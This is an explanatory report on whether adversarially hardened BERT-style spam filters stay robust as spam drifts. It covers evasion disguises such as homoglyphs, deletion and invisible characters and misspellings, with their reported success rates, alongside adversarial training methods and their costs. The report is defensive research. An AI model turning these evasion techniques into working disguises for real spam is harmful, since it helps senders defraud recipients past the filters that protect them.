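# Do adversarially trained language-model spam filters stay robust as spam changes?

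## Spam filters, attacks and drift

A spam filter sorts incoming messages into spam, unsolicited messages sent indiscriminately and in bulk, and ham, legitimate messages. Early filters matched words and phrases against hand-written rules, and later ones used statistics on word counts to classify messages. A language-model filter starts from a pretrained language model, a neural network that has learned general patterns of language from a large body of text. A developer then adapts the model to detect spam by training it further or giving it written instructions.

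Senders disguise their messages to get past such filters, for instance by misspelling the words that give them away. A disguised message is an adversarial example if the filter misclassifies it but a human still reads it the same way. Developers can respond with adversarial training, which means training the filter on correctly labeled adversarial examples to produce a hardened filter. Mail also changes in topic, wording and channel, which is called drift. The question here is whether the hardening still works after the mail has changed.

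### From message to decision

Sahmoud and Mikki (2022), in *Spam Detection Using BERT*, describe a typical filter built on BERT, a language model that Google developed in 2018. A tokenizer splits the message into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. It adds a marker at each end, pads the sequence to a fixed length (512 tokens by default), and replaces each token with an integer. Twelve layers then turn the integers into vectors. Each token's vector depends on the words on both sides of it, so "apple" the fruit and "apple" the brand get different vectors. The opening marker's vector, a list of 768 numbers, represents the whole message, and a small classification layer uses it to label the message as spam or not spam. During training, an algorithm compares this prediction with the correct label and adjusts the model's roughly 110 million weights to reduce the error.

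Write x for the message and h(x) for its 768-number vector. A common form of the last step is

s(x) = σ(w · h(x) + b),

where w and b are learned weights and σ squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1. The filter flags the message as spam if s(x) is at or above a threshold τ. Lowering τ catches more spam and blocks more ham, so somebody has to decide how much lost ham a caught spam message is worth. Real systems often have several thresholds. Microsoft's *Spam confidence level (SCL) in EOP* describes a hosted service that maps each message's spam score to a confidence level and acts on that level, and Microsoft's *Exchange spam confidence level (SCL) thresholds* lets an administrator set different cut-offs for rejecting, deleting and quarantining.

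Prompting is the other way to build a language-model filter. Rspamd, an open-source mail filter, has a plugin that sends a message's displayed text, subject, sender name and links to one of OpenAI's GPT models and asks for the probability that the message is spam. The score comes from a general-purpose model, but the threshold works the same way.

Small disguises can have large effects because of tokenization. A reader takes "f-r-e-e" for "free", but the tokenizer splits it into single letters and hyphens, whose integers differ from those the model learned to associate with spam. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a study of text-message filters, separates alterations that a reader can notice from those a reader cannot. The first group contains added spaces and inserted, deleted or swapped characters. The second contains invisible characters, homoglyphs (letters from another alphabet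 that look the same) and reordered characters. Google (2023) lists homoglyphs, invisible characters and keyword stuffing (padding a message with extra words) among the tricks that senders use against its text classifiers. Attacks that share a mechanism, such as misspelling, form an attack family. The perturbation set, written Δ, is the full set of alterations that a developer assumes an attacker can make.

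Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* that an attacker who alters malware has to keep it working. Δ is similarly limited for spam, because the victim must still be able to read the message and follow the link.

### What surrounds the text model

Spam filters rarely rely on a text model alone. Microsoft Defender for Office 365, for example, filters mail in four phases. The first blocks connections from internet addresses and domains with a bad reputation. The second checks whether the sender is authentic, using standards such as SPF (a public list of the servers allowed to send mail for a domain) and DKIM (a cryptographic signature). In the third, machine-learning models analyze the header, body and links, while other tools open attachments in isolation and look up each link's reputation.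 The fourth runs after delivery, checking links again when the recipient clicks them and, in some cases, removing messages from the mailbox that turn out to be malicious.

The expensive models may process only a small share of the traffic. Rspamd (2024) passes a message to its GPT plugin only if it has enough text to assess and other checks have not already decided whether it is spam.

Most laboratory tests cover only the text model, so their error rates are not the ones users see in their inboxes. A disguised message that gets past the text model may still be caught because its link is on a blocklist. The text model's input also depends on the stages before it, so a change in the reputation system can alter the mix of messages the model receives even if senders do nothing new.

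### Counting errors

In an invented example, a tester runs the filter on 600 ham and 400 spam messages, then disguises the spam and runs the filter on it again.

| | Ham | Spam, unaltered | Same spam, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as spam | 6 | 380 | 304 |
| Delivered | 594 | 20 | 96 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 400 |

Recall is the share of spam that the filter catches, here 380 of 400, or 95%. The false-positive rate is the share of ham that it wrongly flags, here 6 of 600, or 1%. Both measure clean performance, meaning performance on messages that the tester has not altered.

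If the 20 spam messages that the filter missed before the attack stay missed and the disguise gets 76 more through, the attack success rate is 76 of 380, or 20%. This rate counts only spam that the filter caught before the attack. Robust accuracy is the share of messages classified correctly after the attack. It is 304 of 400, or 76%, on the spam alone, and 898 of 1,000, or 89.8%, with the ham included. The same filter and attack give both figures, so a robust accuracy is hard to interpret without its denominator.

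The counts in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) follow this convention. Messages that the classifier got wrong before the attack are excluded from the attack success rate but count as errors in accuracy under attack. A weak filter can therefore look robust if judged by its attack success rate. Suppose another filter catches only 200 of the 400 spam messages, and the disguise gets 20 of those 200 through. Its attack success rate is 10%, half that of the filter in the table, but it catches only 180 of the 400 disguised messages.

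Fawcett argues in *"In vivo" spam filtering* that blocking a legitimate message (a false positive) is usually far worse than delivering a spam message, and that plain accuracy is misleading because it treats the two errors as equal. A developer can raise robust accuracy on spam by flagging nearly everything, so comparisons between filters mean most when their false-positive rates are about the same.

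### Three kinds of drift

In November 2016 Microsoft stopped updating the SmartScreen spam filters in Exchange and Outlook. The existing definitions stayed in place while the mail kept changing, and Microsoft warned that they would probably become less effective.

Let P_t(x, y) be the probability that a message arriving at time t has text x and label y, where y is spam or ham. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, define drift between times t and u as any difference between the two distributions:

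P_t(x, y) ≠ P_u(x, y).

Since P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x), any change in P(x, y) must involve a change in the mix of messages, P(x), the chance that a given message is spam, P(y|x), or both. It is useful to consider changes in the overall share of spam, P(y), separately, although Webb and colleagues note that P(y) cannot change unless one of the other two does.

Drift can change P(x), the mix of messages a filter receives. In April 2003, sellers of playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted" advertised them mainly through spam, and Fawcett describes a blizzard of these messages that soon died down. An unsolicited advert for the cards was spam throughout, and only the number of adverts changed. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) notes that this kind of change is also called virtual drift, because the correct boundary between the classes stays where it was. A filter can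 still get worse, because its own boundary is only an estimate and may be poor in regions where the training data had few examples.

**P(y), the share of spam.** In 2002 a large number of poorly secured mail servers came online in Asia, chiefly in Korea and China, and spammers used them to send a surge of mail worldwide. In the pure case the text of spam and the text of ham each stay the same and only the proportions move. As *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes, P(y|x) can change even so. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

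P(spam|x) / P(ham|x) = [P(x|spam) / P(x|ham)] × [P(spam) / P(ham)].

If a phrase is four times as common in spam as in ham, and half of all mail is spam, a message containing that phrase has an 80% chance of being spam. If the spam share falls to one fifth, the chance falls to 50%, but a filter with fixed weights still gives the message the same score. The change in spam share does not affect recall or the false-positive rate, because each is calculated from only one class, but it lowers precision, the share of flagged messages that are spam. For the filter in the table, precision drops from 98.4% to 91.3% if spam goes from 40% of mail to 10%.

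P(y|x), the probability that a given text is spam, can change over time. Suppose a courier company texts its customers "Your parcel is waiting, pay the remaining fee here", and fraudsters copy the message word for word. The same text is now more likely to be spam than it was last year, so a decision boundary that used to be correct is now wrong. Lu and colleagues call this actual drift, and add that in many applications it occurs together with a change in P(x), the distribution of texts. If the copy is exact, retraining on the text cannot separate spam from legitimate messages, and the filter needs other information, such as who sent the message or where the link goes.

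Whether drift is actual or virtual depends on what the filter takes as its input, x. Fawcett observes that words such as "nigeria" and "assistance" did not strongly predict spam until the scam about moving money out of a Nigerian bank became popular. For a filter that counts single words, this was a change in P(y|x), because the same words became stronger evidence of spam. For a filter that takes in the whole message, it was mostly a change in P(x), because a stranger's offer of a share in a Nigerian fortune had always been spam. Language-model filters take in the whole message, which may turn some actual drift into virtual drift but does not remove it.

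### Drift that the filter causes

Unlike the playing cards, much drift is a response to filters. When filters began to check subject lines and then message bodies for telltale phrases, senders started to break up words with punctuation and stray HTML. Bhowmick and Hazarika (2016), in *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering*, report that retraining worked well enough against such disguises that spammers abandoned one technique for newer ones. Gmail's staff see similar changes within a single holiday season. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, writes that a second wave of attacks typically arrives late in the season "as attackers adjust and try new things".

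Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, treat this adversarial drift as a special case in which only the malicious class changes, and it changes in order to get past the filter. The direction of the change depends on the filter in use, because an attacker sends probes, observes which ones the filter accepts, and builds further messages around those.

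How well senders can adapt to a filter depends on the feedback they get. Some get none and have to guess. Others can open a mailbox with the provider, send themselves variants and see which reach the inbox. This shows them the filter's decisions but not its scores. Microsoft's hosted service writes the spam confidence level into a header of each message, so a sender with a mailbox there could in principle read a coarse score too. Even without deliberate probing, if senders keep using whatever got replies last month, blocking alone will select for messages that the filter misses.

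Sethi and Kantardzic's argument implies that adversarial training changes later spam because it changes the filter that spammers try to evade. Spammers wrote the messages in an archive to evade the filters of their day, so replaying those messages cannot show how spammers would have responded to an adversarially trained filter. The archive is still useful for testing drift that has other causes, including changes in legitimate mail (ham) that are unrelated to evasion.

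### Four questions in one

"Does the hardened filter stay robust as spam changes?" contains at least four questions, and each needs a different measurement.

1. Does the filter still catch ordinary new spam? The measure is recall, at a stated false-positive rate, on unaltered mail that is all later than the training data (a time-ordered test).
2. Does it still resist the old attacks when senders apply them to new messages? The tester takes recent spam, disguises it with the attack families used in training, and measures robust accuracy and attack success rate.
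3. Does it resist new attacks? That calls for held-out attacks, which the developer left out of training, or for adaptive attacks, which the tester generates afresh against the current filter with its defence in mind.
4. Does either kind of robustness, to old attacks or to new ones, survive an update? The tester repeats the measurements after the developer has trained the filter further on recent mail, and looks for forgetting, the loss of something that the filter had learned before.

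In this invented example, a filter's hardening carries over to a new spam topic but does not protect against a new disguise. In 2024 a developer trains the filter mostly on prize and loan spam and hardens it against digits in place of letters ("pr1ze", "l0an"). The filter blocks messages that score above 0.80. In 2026 a new text message circulates: "Unpaid road toll. Pay today to avoid a penalty", with a link. The plain version scores 0.91 and "Unpa1d r0ad t0ll" scores 0.86, so the filter catches both, although the training data contained no road toll spam. Then the sender replaces some of the letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones, the score falls to 0.35, and the message reaches the inbox.

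The developer now updates the filter on last month's reported spam, nearly all of it spelled normally. The plain toll message's spam score rises to 0.97, but the score for the version with digits drops to 0.62, so the filter delivers it. On a test using only unaltered mail, the update would look like an improvement.

The opposite failure is also possible. Another hardened filter might give the plain toll message 0.60 and miss it, yet give the version with digits 0.88 and catch it, because it learned from adversarial training that digits inside words are a sign of spam. It would resist the old attack but fail to recognise the new spam. The attack success rate would not reveal this problem, since it excludes messages that the filter missed before the attack. The false-positive rate might, if the test set includes legitimate messages with digits inside words, such as "c u l8r".

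## How adversarial training hardens a text filter

Ordinary training adjusts a filter's weights until its average error on the training messages is small. Adversarial training tries to keep the error small even when an attacker alters each message in the most damaging way available. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, give the standard objective, which in this report's notation is

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_δ∈Δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

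θ is the set of all the filter's weights. D is the distribution of messages x and labels y that the training data come from, and E is the average over D. The attacker picks an alteration δ from the perturbation set Δ. For text, x + δ means the message with the alteration applied. L is the loss, which is small when the filter gives the correct label a high probability. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a spam message with a spam score of 0.95 has a loss of 0.05, and one with a score of 0.35 has a loss of 1.05.

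For each message, the inner maximum is the highest loss that any alteration in Δ can cause. The outer minimum is taken over the model's weights, to make the average of these worst-case losses as small as possible. Δ includes leaving the message unchanged, so the worst-case loss is never lower than the loss on the original message.

### Why the worst alteration is hard to find

An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly, using the gradient (the rate at which the loss rises as each input changes) to choose the direction of each change. Text can't be changed this way because there is nothing halfway between two words. The attacker has to try replacing whole words, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the message. Yoo and Qi (2021) calculate in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* that a message of N words, each with M possible substitutes,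 has (M + 1)^N − 1 altered versions. A 20-word message with five substitutes per word has about 3.7 quadrillion, and a filter that scored a million messages a second would need more than a century to check them all.

Testing a spam filter on a short, fixed list of alterations cannot replace searching for alterations that fool it. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) compares an image classifier for handwritten digits with a text-message spam filter built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Gradient-based attacks lowered the digit classifier's accuracy further as larger changes were allowed. A predefined set of text alterations barely changed the spam filter's confidence in the examples shown. The filter may be robust, or the alterations may have missed its weak points, and a few example messages are not enough to tell which.

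An altered message also has to keep its meaning, or its label may no longer be correct. "Complimentary" can replace "free" in an advert but not in "are you free on Tuesday?". Zhu and colleagues note that, because meaning depends on context, it is unclear how to guarantee correct labels after such replacements without asking people. Developers use rules instead. For visible misspellings, *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* allows changes only to the 500 most frequent spam keywords, with at most one character changed in each, and none to links, email addresses or phone numbers. Yoo and Qi, who replace whole words, require the substitute to be the same part of speech and use a second language model to check that the sentence still means roughly the same thing.

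In practice, an attack on text has three parts: a transformation that proposes changes, constraints that reject unsuitable ones, and a search algorithm that selects what to try next. The search may not find the most damaging change, so the loss it finds is a lower bound on the inner maximum. A weak search can therefore make a vulnerable filter look well trained.

### One message through one round

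Suppose a filter with a threshold of 0.5 is in training, and one of the training messages is "Your account is on hold. Confirm your details today", followed by a link. The filter gives it a spam score of 0.94. (The message and the scores are invented.)

1. **Search.** The program uses the gradient to rank the words by their influence on the loss. "Confirm" comes first and "hold" second. It tries the permitted alterations of "confirm", rejects those that break a constraint, and keeps the one that lowers the score most, to 0.71. Altering "hold" as well brings the score down to 0.42, which is below the threshold, so the search stops.
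2. **Labeling.** The program gives the altered message the original's label, spam. Nobody checks it by hand, so the label is only as reliable as the constraints.
3. **Update.** The loss is 0.06 on the original and 0.87 on the altered copy. The training algorithm changes the weights to reduce both.

The size of the correction follows from the filter's last step, s = σ(w · h + b), where h is the vector that represents the message. For a spam message, one step of gradient descent adds η(1 − s)h to w, where η is a small step size. The factor 1 − s is 0.06 for the original and 0.58 for the altered copy. If their vectors have similar lengths, the altered copy moves w nearly ten times as far. Disguised spam that fools the filter thus changes it much more than messages it already handles well.

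One update might raise the altered copy's score only from 0.42 to 0.44, so hardening takes many updates on many messages. These updates also change the layers below the last one. Yoo and Qi used six attacks to alter texts and compared the vectors that BERT produced for the original and altered versions. After adversarial training, the average distance between the two vectors was smaller for every attack. This suggests the model had learned to treat the two versions as nearly the same text, besides moving the boundary between the classes.

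### Adding examples once

The simplest method runs the search once. The developer trains a filter, attacks a sample of the spam in its training data, adds the successful disguises to the data with the label "spam", and trains again. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* uses this method with a tenth of the spam and nine kinds of attack. The method requires one search and one more training run, and Δ can include any alteration the developer can program.

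Adversarial training's weakness is that every added example targets the old filter. Retraining changes the weights, which may open new weak points that nobody has searched for. Yoo and Qi's results show how much this can matter, although their models classified film reviews as positive or negative. A hardened model correctly classified 94.6% of 1,000 altered reviews that had fooled an ordinary BERT model, but the same attack succeeded 12.7% of the time when run afresh against the hardened model. For TextFooler, an attack left out of training, the hardened model classified 94.0% of the old examples correctly, but a fresh attack succeeded 66.0% of the time.

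### Regenerating examples each epoch

Yoo and Qi's method, A2T (short for "Attacking to Training"), repeats the search as the model changes. An epoch is one pass through the training data. In their experiments, the model first trains for one epoch on unaltered text. Before each of the next three epochs, the program shuffles the data and attacks the current model until it has altered copies equal to 20% of the training set. When an attack fails, it moves on to another text. The model then trains on the originals and the copies together, minimizing

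L(θ, x, y) + α L(θ, A(θ, x, y), y),

where A is the attack and α sets the weight of the altered copies. Yoo and Qi set α to 1. Because A depends on θ, the examples change as the weights do. The separate first term keeps the unaltered texts in the training as well.

Image classifiers often train on new adversarial examples at every update. Yoo and Qi considered this impractical for text because the attack needs other neural networks to check its output, and these compete with the model for memory on the graphics processor. They also designed a faster attack, A2T. TextFooler ranks words by deleting each one in turn and running the model again, which can take hundreds of runs for a long text, while A2T ranks all the words from a single gradient calculation. A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 film reviews, and TextFooler took 17,268.

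Even so, the search takes more than six and a half hours before each adversarial epoch on film reviews. The training set has 20,000 reviews, so each adversarial epoch needs 4,000 altered copies, and each attack takes about six seconds. The search takes longer if some attacks fail. Text messages are much shorter than film reviews and should take less time.

Training BERT against an attack cut that attack's success rate from 42.9% to 12.7% on film reviews and from 25.4% to 11.5% on Yelp business reviews. Yoo and Qi varied the share of altered copies from none to 100% of the training set, and the model was most robust at 20%.

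A2T's Δ contains only word substitutions, mostly synonyms, and leaves out misspellings and lookalike letters, which matter more for spam. A developer could replace these substitutions with a character-level attack and keep the same training schedule.

### Perturbing word vectors instead of words

FreeLB avoids the search over words by adding δ directly to the embeddings, the vectors that a language model first looks up for each token, so it never writes an altered message. Embeddings are continuous, so a program can shift them slightly and follow the gradient, as it would with pixels. Δ is the set of all shifts whose overall size is at most a chosen limit ε.

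The program starts from a small random shift and repeats one step K times:

δ ← Π(δ + a · g/‖g‖).

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, and a is the step size. The step moves δ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If δ is then larger than ε, the projection Π shrinks it back to that limit.

Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the model to calculate the gradient. Ordinary training needs one such pair per update, while the standard version of this method needs K pairs just to find δ. Zhu and colleagues observed that each backward pass can also give the gradient for the model's weights with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages these weight gradients over the K steps and then updates the weights once. It still takes several times as much computation as ordinary training, but it needs no synonym lists and no second model to check meaning.

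Zhu and colleagues argue that this attacker is strictly stronger than one who edits text, because it can reach vectors that correspond to no real word. That is true only for edits that stay within Δ. Shifting the embeddings cannot change the number of tokens, so inserting a sentence or breaking a word into more tokens falls outside Δ however large ε is. Replacing one token with another may also need a shift larger than ε. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a related weakness in models that rank search results and models that grade chatbot answers. Training them against small gradient-guided perturbations did not reliably protect them from inserted content. Padding a spam message with innocent text is also an insertion attack.

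Zhu and colleagues tested FreeLB on ordinary language tasks, where it raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a benchmark of nine such tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. The training made the model more accurate, but they did not set out to produce disguised messages, and the scores are no evidence that the model would resist a spammer. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) has since used the same shortcut in security work. It calls an exhaustive search over rephrasings intractable and instead perturbs the numerical features that its detector takes as input.

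| Method | When the search runs | Main extra cost | What Δ covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding examples once | Once, against the old filter | One search and one more training run | Whatever attacks the developer runs |
| A2T | Before each adversarial epoch, against the current model | Attacks on about a fifth of the data, every epoch | Word substitutions that pass the meaning checks |
| FreeLB | During every update | K forward and backward runs instead of one | Small shifts of the embeddings, with the number of tokens fixed |

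### SpamDam's test on a multilingual filter

In *SpamDam*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the first method on spam. They collected more than 76,000 spam text messages that people posted on Twitter and Weibo between 2018 and 2023, and added two public datasets, which supplied all the non-spam messages. They trained a multilingual version of BERT on these data. It caught 99.53% of the spam in a randomly chosen test set.

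They then attacked the filter with alterations a reader cannot see: invisible characters, homoglyphs, reordering characters and deletion characters. A deletion character is a control code that removes a neighboring character from the display but leaves it in the text the filter processes. An optimization program chose up to five alterations per message, using only the filter's output. The test used 250 spam messages in 14 languages.

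Deletion characters were the most effective, letting through 6.8% of the spam with one per message, 14.0% with up to three, and 20.0% with up to five. Invisible characters had no effect. The deletion attack worked on English and Spanish messages but never on Chinese or Indonesian ones. Promotional spam was easier to disguise than fake account alerts, with success rates of 15% and 3%. Li and colleagues suggest that promotions lie closer to the boundary between spam and legitimate messages.

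To harden the filter, the researchers sampled 5% of all their spam, excluding the 250 test messages, and applied the three attacks that had worked. This produced 1,125 successful adversarial examples, which they added to the original training data before retraining the filter. On the 250 test messages, the success rate of the deletion attack fell from 20.0% to 4.8%, and the rates for homoglyphs and reordering also fell.

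The number of successful attacks fell from 50 to 12 out of 250 messages, or 4.8%. Sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 3% to 8%, but the fall is far too large to be chance. Adding a small number of examples, about 4.5 for every test message, removed roughly three quarters of the successful attacks.

The test favored adversarial training. Training and testing used attacks from the same families, with the same limit of five alterations. The random split also put messages from the same years in both sets, so the experiment cannot show how the filter would handle later spam. In their main account, Li and colleagues do not say whether they searched for new alterations against the hardened filter or reused those made for the old one. The film-review results above suggest that reusing them would make the filter look stronger than it was.

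The base filter was also trained on far more spam than ham, and it wrongly flagged 7.49% of the ham in the test set. When Li and colleagues added ordinary tweets to the test set as ham, that figure rose to 70.79%. A filter this biased toward "spam" is harder to evade, because an attacker has to change a message's score a lot to get it through. A version trained on balanced data wrongly flagged only 0.74% of ham, but Li and colleagues ran the adversarial tests on the unbalanced one. Attacks on a usable filter might have succeeded more than 20% of the time before hardening. Li and colleagues report only that the hardened filter's performance on unaltered messages was comparable to the original's.

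### The cost in clean performance

Hardening an image classifier usually makes it worse on unaltered images. Zhu and colleagues cite accuracy losses of up to 10% and 15% on two standard image datasets. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) reviews one explanation, which is that some features predict the label well but are easy to disturb. A hardened model relies on them less and loses the accuracy they provided. For a spam filter, the exact spelling of a keyword could be such a feature.

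Adversarial training often lowers a text model's performance on unaltered text only slightly, and sometimes improves it. A2T raised accuracy on unaltered text in six of the eight model-dataset combinations that Yoo and Qi tried. BERT's accuracy on film reviews, for instance, rose from 93.97% to 94.49%. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* likewise reports that its training methods often improved both robustness and ordinary performance.

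The quality of the altered texts seems to matter. Yoo and Qi tried a second version of A2T in which a language model proposed substitutes that fit the context, such as "terrible" for "wonderful". This version lowered BERT's accuracy on all four datasets, by up to 2.4 points. They suspect that many of the substitutions changed the meaning of the text, so the model was learning from wrong labels.

The clearest recent figures for spam come from *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, which tested BERT on 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages before and after hardening.

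| | Before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered messages | 99.33% | 98.93% |
| Ham wrongly flagged | 0.30% | 0.82% |
| Spam missed | 1.06% | 1.34% |
| Accuracy on spam with homoglyphs | 41.3% | 99.5% |
| Accuracy on spam with added spaces | 94.1% | 98.7% |
| Accuracy on spam with invisible characters | 94.9% | 94.6% |

Adversarial training covered every kind of attack in the table. It helped mostly against homoglyphs, because the filter already handled added spaces and invisible characters well.

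Hardening raised the number of ham messages lost from 15 to 41 in 5,000, although accuracy fell by only 0.4 points and the paper describes the rise in errors as marginal. If only 5% of incoming messages are spam, the paper calculates that 86.4% of the messages flagged by the hardened filter are spam, so about one in seven is a false alarm. The same formula gives 94.6% for the filter before hardening, or about one false alarm in 18. This is a substantial drawback for users who mind losing ham more than receiving spam. *VanillaBench* (2026) makes the general point for image models that the loss in clean accuracy from hardening is visible only when the hardened model is compared with an unhardened one on the same task.

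The exact loss in performance on clean messages is uncertain for two reasons. First, the paper says in one place that the adversarial examples were made from test-set messages and in another that they were made from training-set messages. If they came from the test set, the hardened filter was trained on altered copies of some of its test messages, and its true clean performance may be worse than reported. Second, hardening can shift all of a filter's scores upward, so a higher threshold might recover some of the lost ham.

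The extra false alarms may occur because the training altered only spam. That is realistic, since senders of ham have no reason to disguise it, but it lets the filter treat the disguise itself as a sign of spam. The filter would then be more likely to block ham that mixes alphabets or contains typing errors. A developer could test this explanation by altering some ham in the same way, labeling it ham, and retraining the filter.

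### What the objective covers

Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. The objective then equals the share of messages in D that at least one alteration in Δ can get misclassified, which is one minus the robust accuracy against the worst attack in Δ. If a filter reduced this share to 5%, a sender limited to alterations in Δ could get at most 5% of messages like those in D misclassified.

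No filter described here has that guarantee, because the developer has only a sample from D and the search may miss the worst alteration. The guarantee would also apply only to an average, so the 5% could include every message of some rare type of scam.

Even a perfect solution to the training objective would not guarantee robustness to alterations outside Δ. Adding an alteration to Δ can raise the maximum loss or leave it unchanged, and training does not limit how far it rises. For example, training a filter only against misspellings does not require it to lower its loss on homoglyphs, though some protection may carry over.

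The same is true of a later D. Suppose the filter's worst-case error is 5% on the kinds of message it trained on and 40% on a new kind, and the new kind grows to 30% of the mail. The overall worst-case error becomes 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 40% = 15.5%, although neither the filter nor the attackers' methods have changed. *Making Adversarially-Trained Language Models Forget with Model Retraining* (Omar and Mohaisen, 2022) reports a similar failure in hate-speech detection, where adversarially trained models did poorly on a new dataset. A developer can repeat the training on newer mail, but until then the 5% applies only to the old messages and disguises.

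## How spam changes and how fast ordinary filters decay

A filter with fixed weights and a fixed threshold always classifies a given message the same way, so its recall can change only if the spam changes, and its false-positive rate only if the ham changes. Recall can fall by at most the total variation distance between the old spam and the new, which is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any set of messages. A distance of 0.3, for example, limits the fall to 30 percentage points. But recall may not fall at all, so evidence that spam has changed does not show that filters have got worse. Even if every topic in the new spam were unfamiliar, the filter would still catch it if the messages scored above the threshold for other reasons, such as an urgent request and a link.

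### Topics and disguises

The longest record comes from email, where Bruce Guenter has collected spam since 1998 at honeypot addresses, which exist only to attract it. In *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam*, a master's thesis at the University of Oregon, Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda (2018) trained filters on this archive for the years 2000 to 2016 and examined which words most strongly indicated spam. In June 2000 and June 2001, these included "Viagra", "free" and "money". By June 2015 and June 2016, they included "shift_jis", a Japanese character encoding, and "ru", probably from Russian web addresses.

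The thesis suggests that spammers had begun using different encodings to get past filters. Another explanation it gives is that its ham may simply have lacked such encodings, since all of it was written by staff at the energy company Enron around 2000 and 2001. A filter trained on these data would treat a Japanese encoding as a sign of spam even if ordinary Japanese business mail used it. The changing weights reflect a real change in the spam, but they make evasion look like a larger part of that change than it was.

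New topics can also attract more attention than their numbers justify. No filter trained before 2020 had COVID-19 scams in its training data, but these scams made up only 1.4% of the 2,017 spam texts from Twitter and Weibo that Li and colleagues sorted by hand for SpamDam. Promotions and financial fraud made up 28% each, and fake account alerts 24%. These are old types of spam, although their wording changes with the brands and services that senders imitate. One Weibo message, for example, was written to look like a notice from an electronic road-toll system that was spreading in China at the time.

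### Channels and languages

A change of channel can hurt a filter more than a change of topic. Li and colleagues trained a BERT filter on text messages and tested it on a public collection of emails. It caught 85.00% of the spam, but only 55.03% of the emails it flagged were spam. About half the collection is legitimate email, so the filter must have flagged roughly 65% of the legitimate messages. Its training messages were mostly spam, which probably raised that share. A filter trained on both text messages and emails caught 99.35% of the email spam.

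The channel also limits which disguises a sender can use. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* reports a test that sent disguised messages from one phone to an Android phone and an iPhone. Homoglyphs and invisible characters arrived intact over both ordinary SMS and RCS, its internet-based successor, but the sending app corrupted characters that reorder text. RCS traffic also bypasses the part of the phone network where operators inspect SMS, so a move to RCS makes spam detection depend more on filters that read the text.

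Some apparent drift comes from how researchers collect messages. English made up 42% of the spam in an earlier Twitter collection and 35% in SpamDam's. But the earlier project searched only with English keywords, while SpamDam searched in several languages and found 27% of its Twitter spam only through the non-English searches. If none of that 27% was in English, English would make up about 48% of the rest. The English share of spam found with English keywords might therefore have risen.

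### The share of spam, and the ham

*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* gives a spam share of 13.4% for the UCI SMS Spam Collection, a public dataset released in 2012, and cites recent reports of up to 35% for SMS worldwide. The difference is not a measured rise, because the first figure describes a research dataset and the second describes traffic. Uncertainty about the spam share also makes precision uncertain. The study's hardened BERT would have a precision of about 94.9% at 13.4% spam and 98.5% at 35%.

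Li and colleagues found 2,051 spam texts reported on Weibo in the first half of 2018 and 6,144 in the second half of 2022, with a dip in late 2020 and early 2021. On Twitter, the number rose until the second quarter of 2020, stayed high for two years and then slowly fell. These counts depend on how many people post screenshots to complain, as well as on how much spam they receive.

There is much less evidence about how ham changes than about how spam does. People post spam to complain about it, but they rarely publish their private messages, and companies seldom release their mail. SpamDam has no genuine ham text messages from after 2015, and the Oregon thesis uses the Enron mail for every year. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* has 40,837 ham messages from a corpus spanning 2012 to 2024, but it splits them at random, so old and new ham appear in both the training and test sets. If filters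 had begun to block more legitimate messages over the years, these studies would be unlikely to show it.

### Spam written by language models

*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) provides the best available measurement of machine-written spam. The researchers, from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email-security company Barracuda, had hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. Nobody can tell for certain whether a language model wrote a given email, so the researchers calibrated three detectors using emails they had generated themselves and emails sent before ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Language models wrote almost none of the older emails, so any that a detector called machine-written were almost certainly false alarms.

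All three detectors showed a steady increase in machine-written messages after ChatGPT's launch. By April 2025, the most precise detector put their share at about 51% for spam and 14% for business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier, usually to obtain a payment. The researchers call these estimates conservative. Greenberg, in *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated*, describes uneven growth, with a continual rise until early 2024, a jump that March, and fluctuations from July.

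Language models seem to have changed the wording of spam more than the schemes. Hao told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly use AI to reduce typos and grammatical errors "rather than altering attack strategies". Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) likewise describes machine-written emails as more formal and polished than those written by people. It adds that attackers appear to be sending reworded versions of the same email to see which get past filters and attract clicks.

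As a result, bad grammar becomes a weaker sign of spam, and blocking exact copies of a known message catches less. The request to pay a fee or open a link is still there for a filter that reads the whole message. A prevalence estimate doesn't measure how much recall ordinary language-model filters have lost because of these changes.

The 51% figure is also narrower than headlines suggested. It covers only mail that Barracuda detected, so the share among messages that slipped through could be higher or lower. Most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken, and some of the emails may have been human drafts that a model polished. The figure dates from April 2025, which is old for a technology that changes this quickly.

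### A filter trained on messages from 2012

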